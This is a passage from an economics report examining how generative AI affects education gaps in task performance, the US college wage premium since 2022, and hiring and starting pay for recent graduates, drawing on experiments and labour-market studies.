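| Follow-up without AI, after doing the task with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Without AI, more educated people scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than less educated people, so the average more educated person outscored roughly 70 percent of the less educated group. With AI, the gap fell to 0.139 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. On this task, less educated people with AI also scored far higher than more educated people without it.

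Of the people who used the AI assistant, 64 percent pasted its text whole into their answers, and heavy users did well regardless of how much effort they made. More educated users gave it more specific instructions and were more likely to mix its text with their own, which may explain why they kept a small lead.

A clear education gap reappeared once the assistant was gone. Using it had not harmed anyone's later performance, and the less educated kept a small part of their gain, but the fall in the follow-up gap from 0.30 to 0.20 could be chance. People did much better on the follow-up only if they had used the assistant heavily and made a sustained effort. The follow-up came straight after the task and covered the same problem, so it tested whether people understood their own answers rather than whether they had gained a lasting skill.

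Cruces and colleagues randomised access to AI but not schooling, so some of the more educated participants' lead of 0.548 is probably due to selection. In Spence's model, a narrower gap would cut graduates' pay whether or not schooling had caused the gap.

### When AI widens the gap

AI helped people much less evenly when they had to learn something with it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. Every student could bring one page of notes to the exam.

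The ChatGPT group did better on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most. The students who gained used AI well, asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining their requests. Those who used it badly gained little or did worse. Some beginners also received a list of essential topics in a sensible order, and their results varied less.

The students rated their own skill with AI in a survey beforehand, which is a weak measure. The subject was language models, so students who used them well may have found the subject easier. Because everyone was at university, the trial cannot show how students compare with people who never enrolled. It suggests that college grades are a poor guide to who will use AI well.

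The two tasks differed in how much they left to the user. In Argentina, the assistant already had the report, the problem had a definite cause, and a participant could get a good reply just by asking. The Texas students had to decide what to ask, notice bad answers and remember what they had read. AI tends to narrow the gap when it can produce most of the finished work with little direction, and to widen it when the result depends on the user's choices or on what the user knows afterwards.

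Most of the other studies that Cruces and colleagues review fit this pattern. With an AI assistant, novice customer-support agents resolved 30 to 34 percent more issues per hour, while the most experienced agents' rate changed little. Among management consultants doing tasks within the AI's abilities, the weaker half improved by about 43 percent and the stronger half by 17 percent. But when researchers gave AI business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost. Entrepreneurs have to decide which advice to follow, and they can lose money if they choose badly.

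The gap can also narrow because high performers do worse. A researcher commenting on a post by the economist Guy Lichtinger reports an experiment in which AI improved the work of low performers but harmed that of high performers. The researcher thinks this happened because people who already knew the subject had to deal with a lot of extra information.

These studies used models much less capable than those of late 2026. Better models need less direction, so AI may now narrow the education gap on tasks where it once widened the gap, though that would not help people who must later work without AI.

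### Explanations and finished text

If students let AI do their coursework, a degree may certify less skill, whatever employers pay for that skill. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested this with 211 undergraduates in supervised sessions at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the computer rooms allowed AI and half banned it. All the students then took a short test without AI. A week later, still without AI, they took another test and wrote a second essay.

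Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays were hardly better, but their second ones were clearer and more relevant. The two groups spent the same amount of time on the task, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching.

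Contractor and Reyes used the chat records to sort students by how they used AI. About half of those who used it mainly asked for explanations, and a third mainly had it write for them. Students who asked for explanations kept their test gains a week later, and their unaided essays tended to be better. Students who had AI write for them produced better essays with it but lost that advantage without it. Students chose how to use AI, though, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn. Students with higher grades and admission-test scores also tended to gain more, so AI could widen gaps among students even if it raises the average.

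Other experiments disagree on whether using AI helps people work without it later. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a University of Minnesota experiment in which law students who used AI early in a project did better work later without it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that this result surprised the researchers.

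People at work have less reason than students to use AI in ways that teach them something. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that people tended to complete less of the task when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding. Experts more often broke the work into parts and reviewed the AI's output critically, while novices more often copied it. The sample is too small to measure this trade-off precisely.

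### Patent lawyers after three months with an assistant

The most relevant trial for long training is Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, because its subjects had finished their formal education and were learning on the job. It covered 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. For three months, 90 of the lawyers could use an unreleased Google writing tool in their daily work and 43 could not, according to a Korean summary, Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* ("Results of Google and NBER's experiment on 133 patent lawyers working with AI").

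After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from a fictional inventor's notes. Only the AI group could use the tool. At the end, all the lawyers worked without AI to correct a patent draft full of errors. Typical errors include words like "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Attorneys from another firm marked the work without knowing who had used AI.

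Lawyers with the tool wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations at the first test and 0.38 at the second, and those with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors. On the correction task, the AI group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, according to the newsletter The Signal. That gain came from the senior lawyers, who scored 0.45 higher than seniors who had not had the tool. Junior lawyers did no better on average than juniors without it, though Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of them had strong scores and more had weak ones.

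Autor called the AI tool a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. He explained that only lawyers who already understood the work well could learn from using AI on it. People who use a drafting tool spend more time judging drafts, which is good practice for those who can recognize a bad one.

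The finding about juniors is uncertain because only 24 of them completed the correction task, 17 from the AI group and 7 from the other. The margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors'. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants. The juniors did not get worse on average, and drafting and correcting are different skills, so it would be wrong to say that they lost what they had learned.

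Lichtenberg notes that Google ran and paid for the trial and employs all of Autor's co-authors. The firms also do patent work for Google. These ties are a reason for caution about the reported improvement in drafts, but Google had no obvious interest in finding that its tool failed to teach juniors.

### Why a narrower gap may not mean narrower pay

Economists have often taken trials in which AI helps weaker workers most as a sign that it will reduce inequality. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts the results but disputes the inference, mainly because everyone in these trials does the same task, whereas people with different schooling usually do different jobs. If AI makes lawyers far more productive and hardly changes the work of cleaners, the pay gap between them could widen, even if AI helps weak lawyers more than strong ones.

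The trials also give workers a tool and measure what they do with it, so they cannot show whether an employer would decide it no longer needs those workers. The Argentine results make this limitation more serious, because if most people paste in the assistant's answer, a business could have the assistant reply to the emails itself.

Suppose a company pays high-school graduates $1,000 a week to answer such emails and college graduates $1,500 to negotiate with suppliers. AI lets the high-school graduates answer emails as well as the college graduates could. If the company then automates the emails, the high-school graduates lose their jobs and the college graduates keep theirs. If AI also helps with negotiating, high-school graduates may move into that work, and competition could lower its pay. The trial result would be the same in both cases, but the college graduates' advantage would grow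 in the first and shrink in the second.

Lichtinger's remaining point concerns this movement between jobs, which he models with Hosseini. Trials with a fixed set of participants also miss it, but they are still relevant, because less educated people can enter a graduate job only if AI helps them do the work well enough. The Argentine trial shows that AI can do this for at least one office task. It doesn't show whether employers would hire them or how far pay would fall.

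### Schooling and work without the machine

In the Argentine trial, more educated people did better than less educated people when neither group used AI, both on the task and on the follow-up. So people with more schooling still have skills they can use without AI, although the trial does not show how much of the difference schooling caused. The rise in intelligence scores after the Norwegian school reform is better evidence that schooling causes some of it.

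The patent trial complicates the case for long education, because the juniors had already finished law school. The lawyers who improved with AI had more years of practice. This fits the model by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, in which AI can raise the return to experience while lowering the return to schooling. The trial does not show that law school was unnecessary, since nobody in the trial had skipped it.

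AI might instead raise the value of schooling by helping students learn more each year. In the earlier example from the same model, AI halved the return to a year of school, so students would have to learn twice as much in a year to restore it. The gains at Middlebury were far smaller. People who never enrol can also ask AI for explanations, though fewer may do so without a college setting deadlines and exams.

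The ability to work without AI matters most where someone has to find AI's mistakes. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that American patent practitioners must check the accuracy of what they file, whether or not AI wrote it. This ability also matters where confidentiality prevents people from using AI, or where employers test applicants without it.

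Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, and that these gains may not outlast those experts. The trials support this only in part, since novices often gain the most when working with AI. But if few juniors learn to judge AI's output, people who can will become scarcer, and their pay may rise.

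That holds only while the output needs human checking. In the patent trial, lawyers corrected faulty drafts that an AI system had written. The trial did not test whether a newer model could find the errors by itself. If it could, companies might still pay lawyers to check patents because the rules require it, but they would have less reason to pay extra for a lawyer who does it well.

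## The college wage premium since 2022

Experiments can show that AI narrows the performance gap between more and less educated people, but only wage records can show whether employers now pay less for a degree. The US college wage premium fell between 2022 and 2026, but it had stopped growing years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A break from its earlier upward trend is therefore not in itself evidence that AI had an effect.

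### Two decades of growth, then a plateau

American workers with a college degree earned about 39 percent more than high-school graduates in 1980 and 79 percent more in 2000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *What happened to the college wage premium?*. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, find that the premium then moved between about 67 and 80 percent until their data end in 2023. According to the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, however, the premium kept growing until 2015 and has been flat since.

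Economists usually explain these movements as a race between the supply of graduates and employers' demand for them:

ln(W_C / W_H) = D − (1/σ) × ln(C / H)

The left side is the college wage premium, measured as the log of college workers' pay relative to high-school workers' pay. C and H are the amounts of work the two groups supply, and D is employers' relative demand for graduates. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. The premium rises when relative demand for graduates grows faster than their relative supply, and a given increase in that supply lowers the premium less when σ is high.

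The supply of college graduates grew fast for much of the twentieth century. Katz reports that Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling by age 30 than those born in 1876, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. The gain fell to 0.27 years per decade for people born between 1951 and 1993. The supply of graduates therefore grew more slowly after 1980, while computers were raising demand for them. In the slides for the same talk, Katz attributes three quarters of the difference between the premium's path in 1939–79 and after 1980 to slower supply growth and the rest to faster demand growth.

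Supply explains the plateau less well, because the supply of graduates kept growing at a modest, fairly steady pace. Bengali and colleagues conclude that demand for graduates grew more slowly and that employers found it easier to replace them with workers without degrees. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two groups was about 2.5 in 1961–96 and about 6 in 1997–2023. A rise of 10 log points in the relative supply of graduates would therefore have cut the premium by 4 log points in the earlier period, but by less than 2 in the later one.

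When Bengali and colleagues project the pre-1997 pattern to 2023, it overstates the college wage premium by about 25 log points. This gap had been growing since the late 1990s, so AI cannot explain all of it. More than twenty years of the change came before AI.

### The fall between 2022 and 2026

The economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín measured the recent fall with the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, the premium fell 5.1 log points, from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, or from about 87 percent to 78 percent. They compare people who have at least a bachelor's degree with everyone else, so their figures differ from those that use only high-school graduates as the comparison group.

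*The College Wage Premium Just Fell To Its Mid-1990s Level* (2026), from the personal-finance site The College Investor, reports that graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 percent after inflation over the four years, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 percent. So roughly three fifths of the narrowing came from higher pay for people without degrees. It gives the 1979 premium as about 51 percent, so the fall undid about a quarter of the increase since then.

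Azar and his co-authors link part of the fall in the college wage premium to AI. They score each occupation from 0 to 1 by how much of its work a language model could speed up. They then estimate that pay in a fully exposed occupation fell by 8.6 log points relative to pay in an occupation with no exposure. Finally, they multiply this by 0.171, the difference in average exposure between graduates (0.473) and other workers (0.302). The result is about 1.5 log points, or roughly 28 percent of the total fall. Other versions of the estimate go up to 32 percent.

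Bengali and colleagues describe these patterns as "noncausal". They compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones, so anything else that raised pay for builders or cleaners would look like an effect of AI on office workers. Several other causes are plausible. The paper cites research by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, who found faster wage growth for less educated workers during the pandemic and early recovery. Katz's slides list tight labour markets, inflation and remote work, alongside AI, as possible reasons the premium fell short of predictions after the pandemic. About 40 percent of college workers still work remotely, compared with fewer than 10 percent of high-school workers, and some may accept lower pay in return.

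The calculation could also understate AI's role. It uses the jobs that graduates and other workers held in 2022, so it leaves out any loss from AI pushing graduates into lower-paid occupations. The economist Tyler Cowen posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution and wrote that he does not see AI as driving the change, but gave no reason.

The same three economists tested some of the rival explanations in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026), which covers industries such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations within the same industry and year, so that an industry-wide shock such as a rise in interest rates would not distort the result, and they adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home. Median pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure still fell by 4.9 percent relative to pay in those at the 10th percentile. Employment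 did not detectably change, but the share of exposed workers who moved directly to another employer each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Workers with fewer outside offers have less bargaining power, so their pay can fall even if their work is as valuable as before.

Timing is a weakness of the AI explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet that found job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the trend began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. AI may well explain part of the fall in the premium, but even the calculation by Azar and his co-authors leaves about 70 percent of it to other causes.

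They also describe the fall in demand for graduates as the first sustained one in a series that begins in 1914. That claim depends on the model, because in the version Bengali and colleagues prefer, which lets σ change over time, demand for graduates began to fall shortly after 2000. The model by Hassan and colleagues also produces a falling premium without AI, although the decline predicted in an earlier draft was much slower than 5 log points in four years.

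### How much of the premium remains

The college wage premium is still about 92 percent of its 2022 level in log points, and about 90 percent in ordinary percentages. Part of that premium is due to selection. If selection accounts for 47 percent of it, as Kejriwal and colleagues estimate, a degree itself still adds about 30 log points, or 36 percent, to wages. In the earlier investment example, a lasting premium of 24 percent was enough to cover four years of lost wages and tuition of $15,000 a year.

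In that example, a premium that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year is worth the same, on average, as one with that percentage chance of vanishing each year. The degree stopped paying off at about 7 percent a year, or between 5 and 6 percent with tuition included. The fall from 87 to 78 percent is a decline of a little under 3 percent a year, so at the recent pace a four-year degree would still be a good investment. But that pace is an average over only four years, during which AI improved enormously, and the decline could speed up.

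### Pay within the same occupation

A degree can raise pay by getting someone into a better-paid occupation or by raising their pay within an occupation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues studied the effect within occupations, using the same household survey from January 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by an index of AI exposure that other researchers published in 2021, so its makers could not have fitted it to later wages. They compared the most exposed quarter, which includes software developers, accountants and secretaries, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers.

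Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in occupations exposed to AI and 1.7 in other occupations. Afterwards, the return fell to 6.9 in exposed occupations and stayed at 1.7 in the others. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that the return in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the others, with a margin of error of about 0.37 either way. Four years of college therefore corresponded to about 30 log points more pay within an exposed occupation before ChatGPT and 28 after, so about 93 percent of the return remains.

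The return to experience changed differently. For workers three years into a career, the gain from one more year of work rose by 0.26 log points in the exposed occupations. At fifteen years it hardly changed, and at twenty-five it fell by 0.12. Their model of codified and tacit knowledge predicts this pattern. The rise at three years might also come from a change in who gets hired. If employers took on fewer beginners and chose the best, the remaining young workers would earn more without any change in the value of experience. The fall at twenty-five years is less certain, because that return may have been changing before ChatGPT.

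In February 2026 the Dallas Fed reported that the pay gap between experienced and entry-level workers is wider in occupations with more AI exposure. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that this was already true before ChatGPT, when workers with 25 years of experience earned on average 34 log points more than workers with five years in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and 20 log points more in the least exposed quarter. Comparing pay levels therefore cannot settle whether AI has widened the gap.

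The estimated fall in the return to schooling holds up under several checks. The gap between the returns in the two groups was steady for the four years before the release and narrowed in the first year after it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no effect when they moved the date of the shock to January 2020, so the pandemic is an unlikely cause. The estimated fall is 0.49 without computing occupations, where many firms cut staff in 2022 and 2023, and 0.42 with a different exposure index.

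The results for occupations with moderate exposure are more troubling. If AI caused the fall, it should be larger where exposure is greater. The table shows the change after ChatGPT's release, in log points, for each fifth of occupations by exposure, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations | Return to a year of schooling | Return to experience, three years into a career |
|---|---|---|
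| Second fifth | −0.47 | +0.09 |
| Third fifth | −0.48 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Most exposed fifth | −0.61 | +0.25 |

The early return to experience rose more in groups more exposed to AI, but the return to schooling fell nearly as much in the second fifth of exposure as in the top fifth. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reply that it was already falling before ChatGPT in the less exposed groups and not in the most exposed one. That is a reasonable answer, but it means something other than AI could also have lowered the return in the most exposed group.

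The estimated fall in the return to schooling also depends on the kind of AI. When they rank occupations only by exposure to language models, the return falls by 0.14 log points, which could be chance. It falls by 0.70 when they use exposure to image generation instead. A larger fall for language models would have been easier to explain, since ChatGPT is one. They treat this split as exploratory because the two rankings overlap heavily.

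### Why another study finds a rising premium

Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that a 2026 working paper by E. Absawy of Reichman University in Israel uses the same survey and a measure of AI exposure, but finds that the education premium rose. The two studies differ partly in design. Absawy does not estimate how the effect on experience varies over a career, and the studies treat the highest earners differently.

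The Census Bureau, which runs the survey, does not publish the exact pay of very high earners. Until March 2023 it recorded everyone above $2,884.61 a week, or $150,000 a year, at that figure. In April 2023 it began replacing this cap with the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners, recalculated every month. The recorded pay of people above the old cap therefore jumped a few months after ChatGPT's release, even if they earned the same as before.

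If the new recorded figure were $4,500 a week, it would be 44 log points above the old cap. About 11.5 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations earn more than the old cap, so average recorded pay there would rise by about 5 log points without anyone getting a raise. In the least exposed occupations, only 0.7 percent earn more than the old cap, and the rise would be 0.3 log points. More educated workers are more likely to earn above the old cap, so a researcher who didn't correct for the change would see the education premium rise.

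Levy Yeyati and colleagues instead treated each capped worker's pay as an unknown amount above the cap and estimated it from the pay of similar workers. When they applied the old cap to every month from 2018 to 2026, the return to schooling fell by 0.53 log points, almost the same as before. It fell by 0.40 with a lower cap of $2,500 and by 0.45 with a cap of $2,000.

But when they treated the bureau's new figures as actual pay, the fall shrank to 0.09 log points, too small to distinguish from zero. They object that this method gives every top earner in a month the same pay and so hides any extra pay for schooling within that group. Still, the result depends heavily on a small group whose real pay nobody outside the bureau can see. Since the return did not rise even with this method, the cap probably explains only part of the disagreement with Absawy.

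### Other countries

There is little evidence from outside the United States, and the best of it covers earnings in general rather than the premium. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on average earnings or hours and could rule out one larger than 1 percent. The return to schooling could still have changed, because gains for some workers can offset losses for others.

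Debowy, Epstein and Weiss (2026) of the Taub Center, a policy research institute, found that in Israel, workers in occupations where the researchers expect AI to replace people have stronger foundational skills and earn more than other workers. The reward for a given improvement in those skills was no different than in other occupations. The study is weak evidence on whether AI has lowered the return to schooling, because it measures skills rather than years of study and compares occupations rather than changes over time. Research cited by the Cleveland Fed (2025) finds that returns to education worldwide stayed fairly stable while people became more educated, so a sharp fall elsewhere would be unusual.

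### What early wage data can miss

The average premium in 2026 mostly reflects the pay of people who graduated long before ChatGPT. It could stay high for years while the prospects of new graduates got worse, because the gain from a degree grows over a career. *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?* (Deming, 2023) used a survey that followed Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979 for nearly forty years. Graduates earned 27 percent more than other workers at 25 and 60 percent more by 55. The premium also grew with age for every generation born between 1941 and 1990, and researchers have found a similar pattern in Norway.

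Deming estimates that at least half of the growth comes from the occupations that graduates enter soon after college. Thirty years into their careers, 78 percent of graduates were managers or professionals, compared with 24 percent of high-school graduates. College raises pay partly by leading to such jobs, where people keep learning and their pay keeps rising. In occupations with little routine work, real pay was more than 20 percent higher after fifteen years in the job, while in highly routine ones it hardly rose after the first four years.

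If AI took over the work from which young professionals learn, their pay might look normal at 25 and then fail to grow. In the investment example, a premium that grows at Deming's pace over a forty-year career is worth about 8.6 years of high-school pay. A premium that is the same at 25 but stays at 27 percent is worth about 5.6 years, or about a third less. That is still more than the 3.8 years of pay that a student gives up, not counting tuition.

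A small premium among recent graduates would not show that degrees had lost their value, since graduates have always started with a small one. The estimates by Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not show how the premium's growth over a career is changing, because they compare workers of different ages at the same time instead of following the same people. Following people who graduated at 22 in 2023 until they are 55 would take until 2056.

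## First jobs of recent graduates

If AI is reducing the value of a degree, the effect should appear in new graduates' first jobs long before it appears in average pay. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis writes that new graduates in white-collar work usually start with tasks that need only textbook knowledge and slowly acquire the tacit knowledge of experienced workers. If AI does the textbook tasks more cheaply, firms have less reason to hire beginners. The management professor Sampsa Samila asks, "Where do you get the experts?" (IESE, *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility*, 2025).

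Losing the first job would also reduce the value of a student's education. Deming found that much of the payoff from college depends on the occupation a graduate enters soon afterwards. Someone who never gets into a good occupation has paid the full cost of the degree and may miss most of the return.

### Graduates of the most exposed majors

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper released in September, provides the most direct evidence. It links the records of people with bachelor's degrees, including their majors, to employment and earnings records. Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that this method follows graduates wherever they find work, whereas a study of programmers would miss a computing graduate who became a barista.

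Orr and colleagues measured each major's exposure by how much of the work AI could do in the occupations its graduates had entered before ChatGPT. They sorted the majors into ten groups by exposure and kept the groups fixed. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education are among the least. The researchers then compared successive graduating classes, with 2022 as the baseline, to see whether graduates of the exposed majors did worse over time relative to other graduates.

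In the tenth of majors most exposed to AI, the share of graduates with any job in the quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Orr and colleagues compare the loss of earnings to that of graduating into a large recession. Employment fell by less in other exposed groups. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, plotted Orr and colleagues' data and found that by 2024 employment had fallen in every major more than one standard deviation above average exposure. It had also fallen in a few majors with little obvious connection to AI, such as intercultural and international studies.

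About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates. The rest came from a shift from well-paid sectors, such as information and professional services, to retail, restaurants and hotels. In *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, Gioino (2026) pictures computer science graduates ringing up groceries. That probably describes many of them, but an employer's industry does not show what the employee does. Someone who writes software for a supermarket chain, for example, might count as a retail worker.

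The losses shrink with time after graduation. People who graduated after ChatGPT's release also change jobs more often, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then found a better one. But the most exposed graduates do not fully catch up during the study period, and the researchers do not have enough data to judge how long the damage lasts (Palmer, 2026, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*).

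How long a drop in graduates' pay lasts affects the value of a degree more than how large it is at first. In the earlier investment example, college graduates earn 1.6 times as much as high-school graduates, and the premium is worth 12.4 years of high-school pay. If graduates' pay were 13 percent lower for their whole careers, the premium would be worth only 8.1 years. If the 13 percent loss faded steadily over ten years, the premium would shrink by about 0.8 years of high-school pay, and the degree would remain a good investment by a wide margin.

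Pay in the exposed majors was also high to begin with. Orr and colleagues report only changes in earnings, so McClure added Federal Reserve data on early-career pay by major and found that computing graduates still earn more than most. Hill points out that earnings in the most exposed group had begun to weaken before ChatGPT came out. The study cannot separate AI's contribution to the decline from that of other causes.

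### Why unemployment has hardly moved

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), also published in September, finds no such damage. It uses the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because new graduates look for work in June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They expected 2026 to be the first year in which enough firms used AI for its effects to show.

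Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump that summer, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted "sidelined" graduates, who said they wanted a job but were not searching. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the sidelined group had not grown significantly either.

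The two studies are compatible because they count different things. The table shows an invented group of 100 graduates from an exposed major, with numbers chosen to match the Census results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working in professional firms | 75, at $1,300 a week | 58, at $1,210 a week |
| Working in shops and restaurants | 5, at $700 a week | 17, at $700 a week |
| Not working | 20 | 25 |
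| Average pay of those working | $1,263 | $1,094 |

Employment falls by five percentage points and average pay by 13 percent. The unemployment rate would reflect at most the five graduates who lost out on a job, because the twelve who ended up in shops and restaurants count as employed, as do the 58 whose pay fell. If these majors supply a tenth of all graduates and graduates in other majors do as well as before, unemployment among all graduates rises by half a percentage point at most. A household survey could easily miss a change that small.

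The studies also use different baselines. Orr and colleagues measure changes since 2022, and the exposed majors fell behind almost immediately. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four years before it, so their baseline includes any loss that began in 2023. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. Gioino gives the same figure for the second quarter, so the rate was no longer rising by then.

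Fairlie and Wu's result is still evidence against the more dramatic forecasts. AI models improved greatly between the summers of 2025 and 2026, and if firms had responded by no longer hiring graduates at all, some of the effect should have appeared in the data. Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations more exposed to AI, and found some sign of a link only with remote work. That test is likely to be weak for new graduates, because the survey bases an unemployed person's occupation on their last job, and people looking for a first job haven't had one.

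### Fewer beginners

The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no sign of widespread job losses in data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, in firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

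The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations therefore have 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. More experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

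Young people's employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The losses are mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which they call the core of formal education, and complements what people learn on the job.

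The ADP data are strong evidence that beginners have lost ground in certain occupations, but weaker evidence about graduates. The sample includes young people without degrees, such as many customer service workers. Controlling for the education an occupation usually requires shrinks the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. That could mean that something other than AI has hurt jobs for graduates in general, or that AI harms their prospects by replacing what educated people know. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The Dallas Fed reported in January 2026 that, in the Current Population Survey, the share of workers aged 20 to 24 employed in the most exposed occupations fell only from 16.4 to 15.5 percent in nearly three years.

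Government records show broadly the same pattern as the payroll data. Using the Census Bureau's matched records of employers and employees, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired* that firms in the most exposed industries sharply cut their hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds soon after ChatGPT's release. Ten quarters later, employment of that age group in those industries was down 12 percent. Gioino adds that hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but from a smaller base of jobs.

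Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. By early 2025, firms posted about 8 percent fewer openings for occupations where AI could automate ten percentage points more of the tasks. Firms that existed before ChatGPT cut their postings by about as much as the market as a whole, so AI-based start-ups do not explain the fall. Fewer than half of typical advertisements ask for more than two years' experience, so a cut in advertising affects newcomers most. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced online job advertisements in Texas by a modest 2.6 percent overall in 2025.

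### Starting pay

The evidence on pay conflicts more than the evidence on hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms adjusted by employing fewer young people, with little change in base pay. But Azar and colleagues find that pay for new positions fell more than median pay. In data up to June 2026, advertised pay fell by 8.7 percent and starting pay by 10.8 percent in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure, relative to those at the 10th.

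The results differ partly because the studies measure different workers. Payroll records cover everyone in a job, most of whom agreed their pay some time ago. Azar and colleagues look at new positions, where pay responds sooner. Brynjolfsson (2026) also notes that base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which firms can cut without touching salaries. But the starting pay figures are partly estimates. The data company Revelio calculates them from job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and survey data, so a mistake in its formula could look like a fall in pay. Advertised pay does not have this problem and shows a similar fall, which makes a real decline more likely.

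Azar and colleagues also separate seniority from age. Pay fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, and they detect no change in senior positions. Within junior positions, pay fell for every age group, including people over 40. This suggests that the drop was tied to the type of work rather than the worker's age. A graduate who gets past the junior level would escape most of the loss, but would first have to find a junior job.

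Davis, at the Dallas Fed, finds signs that experience has gained value over the same period. He compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in 205 occupations. The difference is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. In occupations that paid nothing extra for experience, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with annual pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower after 2022. In the median occupation, where experienced workers earn 40 percent more, exposure had almost no association with pay growth. In occupations near the top of the range, the same increase was associated with growth 0.2 points higher.

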